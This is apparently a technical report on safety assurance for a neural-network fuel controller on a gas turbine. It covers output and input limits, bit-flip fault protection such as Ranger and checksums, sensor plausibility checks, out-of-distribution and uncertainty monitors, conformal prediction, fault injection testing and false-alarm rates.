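Suppose the team had classified the network as rule-based because the training data paired high speeds with low fuel flows. The team writes down the rule about 103% and measures its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. If only 1% of the test records have speeds above 103%, overall fidelity would still be about 99.1% even if the network broke the rule in 86% of those records and agreed with the team's other rules on all the rest. The team discovers the mistake when it samples 1,000 inputs above 103% and finds agreement in only 140.

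A team can also make the opposite mistake, treating a network as skill-based when it has learned to switch between start-up and normal running. For example, at constant speed, the fuel flow might jump from 0.3 to 0.6 kg/s as the temperature rises from 39% to 41%. A range limit would not detect this because both values are allowed, but a step in the output without a step in the input suggests that the network is switching between modes. The team should then find out whether anyone specified that switch, and what happens if the temperature fluctuates around 40%.

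Even a correct classification of the network does not determine how to handle each situation. For a loss of load, the sensible response is a rule that cuts the fuel if the generator disconnects from the grid. The network has no input for the generator's connection, so at 102% speed and a given temperature it must give the same command whether the load has been lost or the grid is briefly running fast. More records of load loss can help only to the extent that speed and temperature alone reveal the event. The engineers could add an input and retrain, but it would be simpler to put the rule in a conventional program outside the network, where a reviewer can read it.

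### From the level to a technique

The best-documented match is between explicit rules and model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and tests each one for a required property. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) applies it to a robot that must avoid collisions. The conditions and actions in the robot's rules define a set of states, which a model checker can search for unsafe behaviour. The robot also has an independent collision sensor to support the safety claim, and timers that trigger a default safe response if the avoidance comes too late. Because model checking works on the rules themselves, checking rules extracted from a network gives a result that holds for the network only where the network and the rules agree.

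Other matches have partial support. Adler and colleagues list rule extraction as a way to validate a network against requirements, but do not tie it to a level. Winther and Fredriksen recommend safety bags for any AI treated as a black box, so matching them to knowledge-based behaviour in particular is an inference. Matching numerical limits to skill-based behaviour is also an inference, based on the fact that such behaviour consists of continuous quantities. A project with networks at several levels would apply the rows to each network separately, and the last row to all of them.

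| Level of behaviour | Techniques | Reason for the match | What it leaves uncovered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Range limiting, proof of output bounds | Inputs and outputs are quantities, so numerical limits can describe safe behaviour | A command within the limits that is wrong for the situation | Inference |
| Skill-based | Fault detection on inputs | A false reading passes straight into the command | False readings that look plausible | Cummings requires reliable sensors; the technique is an inference |
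| Rule-based | Model checking of explicit rules | Conditions and actions form a set of states that a program can search | Rules that do not suit the situation, late responses | *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* |
| Rule-based | Rule extraction, hybrid networks | Engineers can compare readable rules with requirements | Inputs on which the rules and the network disagree | Adler and colleagues for rule extraction as validation; the level is an inference |
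| Knowledge-based | Safety bag with a conventional fallback controller | The check does not depend on how the network reached its decision | Hazards that the monitor's designers overlooked | Winther and Fredriksen for black-box AI; the level is an inference |
| Knowledge-based | Human approval of slow decisions | A person can bring in context and question the plan | Fast events, tired or overtrusting operators | Cummings for human oversight; the restriction to slow decisions is an inference |
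| Any level | Hardware fault detection, redundancy | Components break whatever the network does | Wrong behaviour that all channels learned from the same data | Inference |

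## Limiting the range of inputs, outputs and internal values

A range limit keeps a value between two bounds or raises an alarm when the value leaves them. It suits skill-based behaviour such as the turbine network's. Engineers can limit the speed and temperature readings that enter the network, the outputs of its 20 internal neurons, and the fuel command that goes to the valve.

### Limits on the fuel command

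The basic output limit is a clamp. If the network computes a fuel flow u, the clamp passes on

v = min(u_max, max(u_min, u))

With u_min = 0.2 and u_max = 1.0 kg/s, a command of 3.7 becomes 1.0, a command of −0.4 becomes 0.2, and a command of 0.6 passes unchanged.

A rate limit restricts how far the flow may move in one time step. If y_(k−1) is the flow sent to the valve in the previous step and r is the largest permitted change, the new flow is

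y_k = y_(k−1) + min(r, max(−r, v_k − y_(k−1)))

The new flow always lies between the previous flow and the clamped command (or equals one of them), so it can't leave the range either.

Suppose the turbine is running steadily at 0.60 kg/s when the command jumps to 0.95. The clamp lets the command through because it is below the limit of 1.0. The rate limit allows a change of 0.05 kg/s per 0.1 s step, so the flow climbs to 0.65, then 0.70, and takes seven steps, or 0.7 s, to reach 0.95. If the jump was a disturbance lasting a single step, the rate limit helps a lot, because the flow rises only to 0.65 and returns to 0.60 on the next step.

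Neither limit checks whether 0.95 is the right flow, so if the network keeps commanding it, the rate limit only delays the rise in shaft speed. Suppose every 0.1 kg/s beyond what the load needs speeds up the shaft by 1% of rated speed per second. The shaft would go from 100% to 105% in about 1.4 s if the flow jumped immediately, and in about 1.8 s with the rate limit. A trip or a monitor might be able to act in the extra third of a second.

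### Where the bounds come from

Bounds on a command should come from a hazard analysis, for which Kurd and Kelly name two suitable methods. In function failure analysis, engineers take each function of the system and ask what happens if it is missing or wrong. In SHAZOP, a hazard study for software, guide words prompt them to consider variations they might otherwise overlook.

Guide words such as "more", "less" and "faster" would work for the fuel flow. Too much fuel overheats the blades. If overheating begins at 1.05 kg/s on the hottest day, an upper bound of 1.0 kg/s leaves a margin. Too little fuel lets the flame go out, which determines the lower bound. A sudden rise in fuel flow can make the compressor surge, meaning the airflow through it breaks down and may reverse. If surge begins when the fuel flow rises by 0.8 kg/s per second, a limit of 0.05 kg/s per 0.1 s (0.5 kg/s per second)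 is safe.

Bounds taken from the training data could easily be different. If the turbine never ran at full power while the engineers were recording, the highest fuel flow in the data might be 0.91 kg/s, and a bound set there would prevent the turbine from producing power that it can safely deliver. If the records include a test in which somebody overfuelled the turbine at 1.08 kg/s, a bound set at that flow would allow the network to overfuel it again.

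Even a well-founded bound can go out of date. In *Establishing a framework for dynamic risk management in 'intelligent' aero-engine control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues (2009) describe bounds from safety analysis as the usual practice for control functions, but warn that the operating context may change. For example, worn blades may tolerate less heat than new ones, so the 1.0 kg/s bound needs review whenever the assumptions behind it change.

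Excessive shaft speed and gas temperature damage the engine, and a limit on fuel restricts them only indirectly. In *Neural network control of a gas turbine*, Nabney and Cressy (1996) simulated an airliner's gas turbine and needed multiple controllers to govern thrust and keep the engine's variables in safe regions.

### What the limiter guarantees, and on what conditions

An output limit is useful because it holds whatever the network does. The flow sent to the valve stays between 0.2 and 1.0 kg/s even if the network has learned the wrong function, a particle has changed a weight, or someone has retrained the network. To support that claim, engineers need to assure a few lines of ordinary code instead of 81 weights. A reviewer can read those lines and trace each one to a requirement.

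The guarantee holds only if the limiter is correct and the network's faults do not reach it. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe a suitable layout on NASA's experimental F-15. The neural network ran on a single research processor with no backup, while the limits and safety monitors ran on a separate flight-critical processor. If the turbine's limiter shared a memory chip with the network, a fault in that chip could corrupt both the network and the limiter's bounds.

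Even a short limiter can contain errors. Computers represent the result of an undefined operation, such as infinity minus infinity, by a value called "not a number". Every greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false. A limiter that only checks whether its input is above 1.0 or below 0.2 therefore passes "not a number" to the valve unchanged, so the code has to test for it separately. The rate limit also needs the previous flow, which is not available after a restart. Starting from the measured valve position is safer than starting from zero.

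### When a limit is too loose or gets in the way

A fixed bound must be wide enough for every normal condition, so it still allows a flow of 0.7 kg/s after a loss of load. Engineers can make the bounds depend on the turbine's state, but the limiter then becomes a monitor, with its own sensors and failure modes.

The opposite problem is a limit that blocks an emergency action. Suppose the load disappears and the controller correctly commands a cut from 0.70 to 0.20 kg/s, the flow that keeps the unloaded shaft at a constant speed. The rate limit spreads the cut over ten steps, or 1 s. During that second the flow is on average about 0.25 kg/s too high, and the shaft speed rises by roughly another 2.5%. If the shaft was at 103% when the cut began, it reaches about 105.5% and is in overspeed, whereas without the rate limit it would have stayed at 103%.

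One fix is to limit only increases in fuel flow and let the flow fall as fast as the valve can close. This is probably right for a generator on the ground, where cutting the fuel too quickly will at worst put out the flame and lose some electricity. In an aircraft engine, losing the flame is also a hazard, so engineers have to find a rate of decrease that is fast enough to prevent the hazard that calls for the cut but slow enough to keep the flame lit.

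Limits can also cause a controller that keeps learning in service to adapt wrongly. If a limiter holds back a command, the machine responds less than expected, and the controller may adapt as though the machine had changed. The aircraft controller in *Software Enabled Control* avoids this "wrong adaptation" with pseudo-control hedging, which adjusts the commands given to the controller so that it does not react to errors caused by the limit. The turbine network does not need this technique because its weights are frozen.

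### Limits on the inputs

Only input limits should be set from the training and test data, because they are meant to keep the network inside the region where engineers have evidence about it. Kurd and Kelly define a faulty input in this way, as one outside a specified set.

The simplest set of allowed inputs is a rectangle, such as speeds from 10% to 104% and temperatures from 5% to 105%. This allows too much, because it includes full speed with a cold turbine even though the records may contain no such case. A finer check divides each input into 20 intervals and accepts only those of the 400 resulting cells that contain enough training and test records. This works for two inputs, but ten inputs would produce about 10 trillion cells, nearly all of them empty, so engineers use statistical methods to detect unfamiliar inputs instead.

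How the software should handle a reading outside the bounds depends on whether the reading could be true. A temperature of −40 °C from a running turbine is plainly false, and the software can reject it and use the last good value for a few steps. A speed of 110% may be true. In the sweep described earlier, the network's command fell by 0.04 kg/s for each extra 1% of speed and stood at 0.62 kg/s at 104%. If an input clamp replaces 110% with 104%, the network commands 0.62 kg/s during a severe overspeed, instead of the 0.38 or so it would have commanded without the clamp if the trend had continued. An input limiter should therefore flag a high speed and hand the decision to something else, and should never clamp the reading and carry on.

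### One flipped bit

Internal limits address a different danger, the random hardware fault that corrupts a number in the middle of the calculation. How bad such a fault is depends on how the computer stores numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and an ordinary value is

±2^(e − 127) × 1.fraction

For 0.5, the exponent e is 126 (01111110 in binary), since 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to e, making it 254, and the value becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives this example for a 16-bit format with the same 8 exponent bits, and shows that flipping a fraction bit changes a value by at most half.

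Syed, Ulbricht and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Fault-Tolerant Methodologies for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) that the same kind of fault does less damage to fixed-point numbers, in which each bit has a fixed value, because their range is much smaller. The weight that changed from 0.5 to 8.5 in the first example of this report was a fixed-point number in which the bit representing 8 had flipped.

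The neuron with a = −2.0, b = 0.5 and c = 2.0 gives 0.45 at rated speed and 90% temperature. If the top exponent bit of b flips, the neuron gives about 1.5 × 10³⁸. With an output weight of 0.4, the network's result is then far too large, and the output clamp reduces it to 1.0 kg/s. This is within range, but it is full fuel when the correct command is 0.60 kg/s.

An internal limit can work better. Between 95% and 105% speed and up to 100% temperature, this neuron never exceeds 0.6. A clamp at 0.6 would leave an error of 0.15, which adds only 0.06 kg/s to the fuel. But during start-up, at 20% speed and 40% temperature, the neuron correctly gives 1.8. If the clamp has to be raised to 1.8 to allow for start-up, the same fault adds 0.54 kg/s and the command hits the output clamp again. Setting the out-of-range value to zero would remove 0.18 kg/s, which is a smaller error than with the clamp at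 1.8 but a larger one than with the clamp at 0.6.

### Ranger and its results

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, the best-known internal limiter. Ranger runs a trained network on about 20% of its training data and records the largest value produced by each activation layer, which applies a function such as the turbine network's max(0, …). It then inserts clamps at those values. A hazard analysis could not supply these bounds, because no single neuron corresponds to a hazard.

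They also clamp the outputs of some operations that follow an activation layer. Suppose one layer has a bound of 10, the next has a bound of 1,000, and a fault between them turns a 2 into 1,026. The later clamp would reduce this value only to 1,000, whereas a clamp of 10 directly after the faulty operation would reduce it to 10.

Chen and colleagues tested eight networks by flipping random bits in the results of their operations, with 3,000 or 5,000 trials per network in the main experiment. They counted an image classifier's output as corrupted if the label changed. For two networks that steer cars, they set four thresholds for corruption, at errors of more than 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees, and averaged the results.

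| Networks | Flipped bits per run | Corrupted outputs without Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers | 1 | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering model | 1 | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Nvidia Dave steering model | 1 | 20.42% | 7.35% |
| Two of the classifiers | 2 to 5 | 47.55% | 0.87% |
| Both steering models | 2 to 5 | 58.38% | 6.97% |

None of the eight networks lost accuracy in normal operation, and the clamps added 0.53% to the number of calculations on average. Tighter bounds did reduce accuracy. On a retrained version of the Dave model, a bound that covered 99.9% of the recorded values instead of all of them cut the rate of errors above 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%, but raised the average steering error without faults from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

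The results for the steering models are more relevant to the turbine, because a classifier can still give the right label after a moderate internal error, whereas any error in a fuel flow reaches the valve. The experiments also left out faults in the last layer, where restricting values does not help, and were based on the assumption that the memory had its own protection.

These percentages apply per fault, so engineers have to multiply them by how often faults occur. If a bit flips once in 10,000 hours and every corrupted output is dangerous, the classifiers' unprotected rate gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. Their rate with Ranger gives 4.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the limit for SIL 2. The Dave model's 7.35% gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is enough only for SIL 1. These figures cover only hardware faults. If a network has learned the wrong response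 to a loss of load, its internal values are still in the normal range, so the clamps don't change them.

### Memory faults, tighter bounds and newer networks

A fault in a stored weight is worse than a fault in a single calculation, because the network reuses the weight. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) used clipped activation functions against such faults, which improved the accuracy of the image classifier VGG-16 by 68.92% on average when one bit in 100,000 was faulty. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on three classifiers. Setting out-of-range values to zero left at most about 1% of outputs corrupted by weight faults, while Ranger's clamps gave much weaker protection. Almost all the damage came from flips in the top exponent bit. This bit is normally 0 because weights are usually close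 to zero, and flipping it to 1 makes the weight enormous.

Chen and colleagues rejected zeroing because it spoiled the results for three of five test images. Only 5 of 50,000 images exceeded the bounds without any fault, and these may well be the same five. If so, zeroing reduces accuracy very little. Geissler and colleagues checked beforehand that no healthy value in their tests exceeded the bounds. At the turbine, the healthy values most likely to exceed the bounds occur during rare events such as a loss of load, when a wrong correction would matter most.

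Loose bounds have the weakness shown by the start-up example. *FitAct* (2021) found that Ranger stopped helping at fault rates above 10⁻⁷, because the clamped value was still large and continued through the network. Separate bounds for each neuron worked better. *Robust Neural Networks* (Morais, 2021) independently compared methods on four image datasets and found that only Ranger and a modified training method, Stimulated Dropout, consistently improved fault tolerance. Stimulated Dropout helped more than Ranger but needed far more computation.

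Designers can also choose an activation function with a built-in limit. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) ranks bounded functions such as tanh, which stays between −1 and 1, above the turbine network's max(0, …) for large errors. However, a bounded function does not limit the effect of a fault that occurs after it. When Chen and colleagues tried this approach on the steering models, between 4.76% and 9.48% of faults still caused errors above 120 degrees, compared with at most 0.27% with Ranger.

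Ranger's clamp placement does not work well in transformers, the type of network behind language models and many newer vision systems. Their attention blocks combine information from the whole input, so one corrupted value can spread everywhere. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) extended the limits to the linear layers inside these blocks. In one object detector, this reduced faulty detections to close to 0% for faults in neuron outputs and below about 3% for faults in weights. A second detector needed a different mix of clamping and zeroing, so engineers cannot assume that a scheme tested on one network will work on its successor.

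The number format can also make a limiter redundant. According to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), in networks that calculate entirely in 8-bit integers, Ranger's bounds are the same as the format's limits in 91% of activation layers, so its clamps add almost no protection.

Ko and colleagues move the range check into the memory with a technique called RangeGuard. Graphics processors already store 16 check bits with every 256 bits of data, and RangeGuard uses them to encode which range each value belongs to. If a value is read back outside its recorded range, the memory controller replaces it with a typical value from that range. In their tests, the language model Llama-3.1 kept nearly its normal accuracy at about a thousand times the error rate at which its accuracy collapsed without protection. A simulated processor ran 0.008%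 slower with RangeGuard. The technique needs a redesigned memory controller, so a team that buys its processors off the shelf cannot add it.

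## Detecting faults in inputs, hardware and predictions

A temperature sensor stuck at 90% passes every range check, because 90% is an ordinary reading. To catch it, engineers need a fault detector, a component that decides whether something is wrong and raises an alarm. Four problems are worth detecting at the turbine, and they need different methods because they show different signs: a failed sensor, a combination of speed and temperature that is absent from the training records, an arithmetic error in the computer, and a fuel command that is probably wrong.

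### Plausibility checks between sensors

A plausibility check compares a reading with what physics and the other sensors allow. Suppose the turbine has two speed sensors and one temperature sensor. Every 0.1 s, the software applies three tests:

1. Rate of change. The shaft is too heavy to gain or lose more than 10% of rated speed per second, so successive speed readings may differ by at most 1%.
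2. Agreement. The two speed readings may differ by at most 1%. The software raises an alarm only if they disagree for three steps in a row, so that noise does not trigger it.
3. Physics. A table from healthy operation gives the temperature to expect at each speed and fuel flow. At rated speed and 0.60 kg/s it gives 90%, and a healthy sensor stays within 3% of that.

The stuck sensor passes all three tests as long as the fuel flow stays at 0.60 kg/s. When the flow drops to 0.45 kg/s, the expected temperature falls to 78% but the reading stays at 90%, so the sensor fails the physics test. But the temperature takes a few seconds to respond to a change in fuel flow, so the table is accurate only when the turbine runs steadily. During a rapid change, when a false reading is most dangerous, the software has to suspend the test or widen its tolerance.

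When two sensors disagree, their readings alone do not show which one is wrong. This hardly mattered for the revised MCAS software on the 737 MAX, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A turbine, however, cannot run without a fuel command, so it needs a third speed sensor or some other way to choose which reading to use.

More fundamentally, plausibility tests miss any fault that leaves the readings physically plausible, as Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. If a weak shared power supply makes both speed sensors read 2% low, they still agree with each other.

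Camera images are harder to check than thermometer readings because no simple rule defines which pixel values are plausible. In their 2025 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues describe how hard it is to turn a safety objective such as "do not hit a pedestrian" into a rule on raw pixels. One solution is to compare the network's result with a measurement from another sensor, such as a laser scanner that measures the distance to the same object. Ferreira and colleagues consider such cross-checks powerful, but mainly for tasks with a geometrical component. For example, a laser scanner can confirm that an object is 20 metres ahead, but not that the network has classified it correctly.

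### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that are unlike anything in the training data, even if they are accurate readings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) connects it to the safety case because safety claims hold only within a stated operating domain, so the system needs a way to detect when it has left that domain.

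Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026) built a deliberately simple detector for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The detector measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. They fitted a statistical distribution to each property over the training images and defined a range of extreme values, for example the outer 1%. In flight, the detector rejects an image if any of the four properties has an extreme value.

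Like the rectangular input limits, this detector misses strange combinations, whereas the Mahalanobis distance takes account of how quantities vary together. Suppose that in the turbine's records the speed averages 90% with a standard deviation of 6%, the temperature averages 80% with a standard deviation of 8%, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If z_s and z_t are the numbers of standard deviations by which a new speed and temperature differ from their averages, the squared distance is

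d² = (z_s² − 2 · 0.9 · z_s · z_t + z_t²) / (1 − 0.9²)

A speed of 99% with a temperature of 92% puts both readings 1.5 standard deviations above average and gives d² = 2.4. The same speed with a temperature of 68% gives d² = 45, although neither reading is unusual alone. If the records are normally distributed, only 1% of them have a d² above 9.2, so 9.2 is a reasonable threshold.

For images, engineers often apply such a distance to the values inside the network instead of the pixels. They then have to choose a layer, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidelines for doing so.

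### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output

After a loss of load, the turbine is at 102% speed and, say, 90% temperature. The squared distance is 5.6, well below the threshold, because the records include many moments when the grid ran slightly fast. The detector therefore raises no alarm while the network commands 0.7 kg/s and the shaft accelerates towards overspeed. At 99% speed and 68% temperature the detector does raise an alarm, although the network's command there may be good.

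*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) treats detecting inputs from outside the training distribution and detecting inputs that lead to errors as separate tasks. Dario and colleagues, building on that work, call unfamiliarity at best a rough proxy for error. These papers and the 2025 survey come from overlapping groups of researchers, so they are not independent confirmations. Li, Lu and colleagues, a separate group, make a related argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that common methods wrongly treat an uncertain prediction, or a large distance between internal values, as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. They found that using larger models, adding data and combining the two kinds of score did not solve this problem.

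An engineer should therefore check what a published detector was designed to detect. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) tested a statistical distance on images that a classifier had got wrong, and the distance flagged them as unfamiliar. The trial does not show how many correctly classified images the method would also have flagged. According to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), evaluations usually treat wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs separately, although a system in service encounters both. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses wrong predictions more directly by training a monitor to predict when an object detector has missed a person. The equivalent for the turbine would be a monitor trained on commands that led to overspeed, but few such records exist.

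### Checksums on the network's arithmetic

The activation limits described earlier catch a hardware error only if it pushes a value out of range. A checksum can also catch errors within the range, because it calculates the same total in two ways.

Each of the turbine network's 20 neurons first computes a_i·s + b_i·t + c_i. Before installation, the engineers add up the a, b and c values across all 20 neurons and store the sums A, B and C separately. In operation, the software computes A·s + B·t + C and compares it with the total of the 20 neurons' results before negative values are set to zero. The two should be equal. If a particle changes neuron 7's b from 0.5 to 8.5, then at 90% temperature (t = 0.9) they differ by 7.2.

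A second checksum locates the error. The software multiplies each neuron's result by the neuron's number before adding, and compares this total with a second set of stored sums. An error of 7.2 in neuron 7 produces a difference of 7 × 7.2 = 50.4, so dividing 50.4 by 7.2 gives the neuron's number. Subtracting 7.2 from that neuron's result corrects the error without repeating the calculation. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes this scheme for the large matrix multiplications in modern networks, assuming each row contains at most one error.

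Storing the sums in advance is important because if the software adds up the weights in memory during each run, a corrupted weight affects both totals and they still match.

In practice the totals never agree exactly, because computers round. The threshold has to be above the rounding differences but below the errors worth catching. The classical formula for the threshold fails for long sums in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large networks. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) instead measured the rounding differences, using about 80 million row comparisons from 20,000 fault-free multiplications. Khosla used their distribution to estimate a threshold that would give one false alarm per million multiplications.

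Khosla then flipped bits in the results. The checksum caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent, or 76%, short of the 90% target he had set before collecting data. It caught none of 600 flips in the lowest fraction bits, but those changed a value by about 3% at most. The missed exponent flips are more worrying because flipping an exponent bit at least doubles or halves a value. Khosla also found that his analysis had counted some of the most obvious failures as misses because it lacked the separate test for non-finite numbers that the turbine's limiter also needs.

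A high detection rate for artificial bit flips does not carry over to defective chips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports checksum tests on production machines known to make silent errors. The checksum raised frequent alarms on only one machine, and few or none on the others. The errors it missed may have been too small or occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The machines had already passed the manufacturer's tests, which may have removed those with large, easily detected errors. A checksum is still worth having, and it adds little computation.

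### A small network that detects corrupted computations

*Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, 2020) describes another approach, by Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid, in which a small second network monitors the values a large one produces and learns to recognise the anomalies that hardware errors cause. Schorn and colleagues tested it on a network that recognises road signs, using several consecutive, similar images to improve detection. The second network is small enough that engineers can install three copies to protect it against its own hardware errors.

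Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, describe in detail how to build a similar detector. They took images that a classifier had labelled correctly, flipped one random bit in one of the classifier's parameters, and ran it on the images again. They recorded its raw scores for all classes and whether the label had changed. They then trained a small network to tell wrong labels from right ones using only the scores. This can work because each label usually comes with a typical pattern of scores for the other classes. In their example, a bit flip made a network that reads handwritten digits mistake a 5 for a 7. Its score for 6 was among the highest, but for a real 7 that score is normally the lowest.

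In tests on five image classifiers, the method caught between 91% and 95% of the wrong labels and raised false alarms on 2.6% to 12% of the right ones. The extra network added about 1% or less to the number of parameters, and the original classifier needed no changes.

The turbine network has only one output, so a supervising network would have no relationships between outputs to learn and would have to read the 20 neurons instead. Speed and temperature determine all 20 values, so a single corrupted value would usually conflict with the other 19. However, for a network this small, the checksum does the same job without training, and a reviewer can understand it. A supervising network is more worthwhile where the main network is large and a supplier will not allow changes to it.

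### Uncertainty estimates and rejection

A network can give a wrong command even when the sensors and the computer work. To catch such errors, engineers can estimate the network's uncertainty and reject its output when the uncertainty is above a threshold. Most classifiers give each class a score that looks like a probability, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that these scores are often overconfident. The turbine network doesn't produce such scores.

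Monte Carlo dropout is a popular way to estimate a network's uncertainty. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. With Monte Carlo dropout, this continues in operation, and the software runs the same input many times and measures how much the answers vary. Suppose engineers have retrained the turbine network with dropout. In normal operation, 50 runs give an average of 0.60 kg/s with a standard deviation of 0.01 kg/s. At 99% speed and 68% temperature, the standard deviation is 0.08 kg/s. With a threshold of 0.04 kg/s, the software accepts the normal command and rejects the other.

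Fifty runs take almost no time with a 20-neuron network but may take too long with a large vision network in a moving car. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that current approximations are either too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical use, although they expect this could change soon. In a benchmark reported by Forsberg and colleagues, every uncertainty method tested did better than the classifier's own scores, but none was best overall. The methods that did not use repeated runs rejected more answers, both wrong and right.

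After the loss of load, the 50 runs would probably all give about 0.7 kg/s, because the inputs do not show the event and 0.7 was correct for nearly all the training records near 102% speed. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) offer a partial remedy for an automated parking system. They combine the network's uncertainty with measured conditions such as fog, rain and lighting, which they select through a hazard analysis. Engineers could similarly add the state of the generator's connection to the uncertainty estimate for the turbine.

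### What conformal prediction guarantees

The choice of a threshold such as 0.04 is a matter of judgement. Conformal prediction replaces it with a threshold that has a guaranteed error rate, and Luo and colleagues adapt the method to warning systems.

In the turbine example, a simulator predicts how close the shaft will come to overspeed within the next two seconds, and this predicted margin serves as the safety score. The engineers collect 39 past situations that ended in overspeed without intervention and compute the score the simulator would have given each one. The largest of these scores, from the case that looked safest, becomes the threshold. In operation, the system warns whenever a new score is at or below the threshold.

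The system misses a dangerous situation only if its score is higher than all 39. If the new situation is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 40 is equally likely, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 40 ranks. The chance that it ranks highest is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. More generally, with M unsafe cases and a setting ε that controls how cautious the system is, Luo and colleagues prove that it misses at most

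ε + 1 / (M + 1)

of the dangerous situations. A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it does cause more false alarms. For a target of 5%, the algorithm needs more than 19 unsafe cases, because with fewer it has to warn every time. They found about 30 enough for good results. On real driving data, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee and false alarms were below 1% in many of their set-ups.

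This is surprisingly little data. Engineers would need 59 dangerous situations without a single miss to show with 95% confidence that an existing detector misses fewer than 5% of such situations. But the guarantee here is also weaker, because it applies to each new situation separately, averaged over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. Misses can therefore still come in clusters. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for a driver who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet.

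The exchangeability assumption can also easily fail. If all 39 cases come from a new turbine in summer, a worn turbine in winter may respond differently, and the 2.5% no longer applies. Engineers then have to collect new cases, which is easier with a simulator than at a power station.

Even a valid 5% miss rate provides limited assurance by itself. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 hours and every miss ends in a dangerous failure, the failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the limit for SIL 1 but not SIL 2.

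### Testing with injected faults and shifted data

Real faults are too rare to test a detector with, so engineers create them. In fault injection, they choose a fault model, such as a bit that flips once or, in Syed and colleagues' survey, a circuit line permanently stuck at 0 or 1. They apply it at a random place and time, run the system, and record whether the fault was harmless, detected or missed. For a margin of error e, the number of runs should be

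n = Z² · p(1 − p) / e²

where Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and p is the proportion to estimate. The cautious choice is p = 0.5, which gives 9,604 runs for a margin of one percentage point. That is enough to show a detection rate of about 90%, but far too few to show that a detector misses only one fault in 10,000.

The result also depends on how many faults the engineers inject. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) describes injecting 1,442,840 bit flips, an average of about 38 per run, into a simulated chip design for the Belle II physics experiment. In one stage of the design, 53% of runs passed when the number of faults followed a proportional rate, and 0.03% passed at a fixed rate. Neither figure means much until engineers relate it to the fault rate expected in service.

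Engineers test detectors for unfamiliar inputs by altering the input data. Dario and colleagues used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had never seen, and made 15 altered versions of each image by adding blur, fog, noise or other disturbances at three strengths. The recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, so a check on the flight path could not detect the changes. The researchers measured how many dangerous images the monitors rejected and how many safe ones they rejected by mistake. Mistaken rejections reduce availability, the share of time in which the system can do its job.

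Small tests can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor for a driving network gave no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios and warned of over 93% of failures, missing two. Two misses at that rate imply that the test included about 30 failures. At 95% confidence, these results are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3% and a miss rate of up to about 20%. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a comparison in which several published detectors performed poorly despite good results in their original papers.

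### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is faulty, and that a detector catches 95% of faulty inputs but raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy ones. A million inputs then divide as follows:

| | Faulty inputs | Healthy inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| No alarm | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 alarms are right, or about 4.5%, and the detector still misses 50 faults.

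Published precision figures (the share of alarms that are right) can hide this effect. Cano-Páez and colleagues' best result was 97% precision, with 95.4% of wrong labels caught and false alarms on 2.6% of correct ones, but wrong labels made up half of their test data. If 1 in 1,000 labels were wrong, the same detector's precision would be about 3.6%.

At ten inputs per second, the turbine processes a million inputs in 28 hours, and a 2% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm about every five seconds. If every alarm shuts the turbine down, the turbine produces no electricity. If the alarms go to an operator instead, 21 out of 22 will be false, and the operator will soon stop investigating them, including the real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

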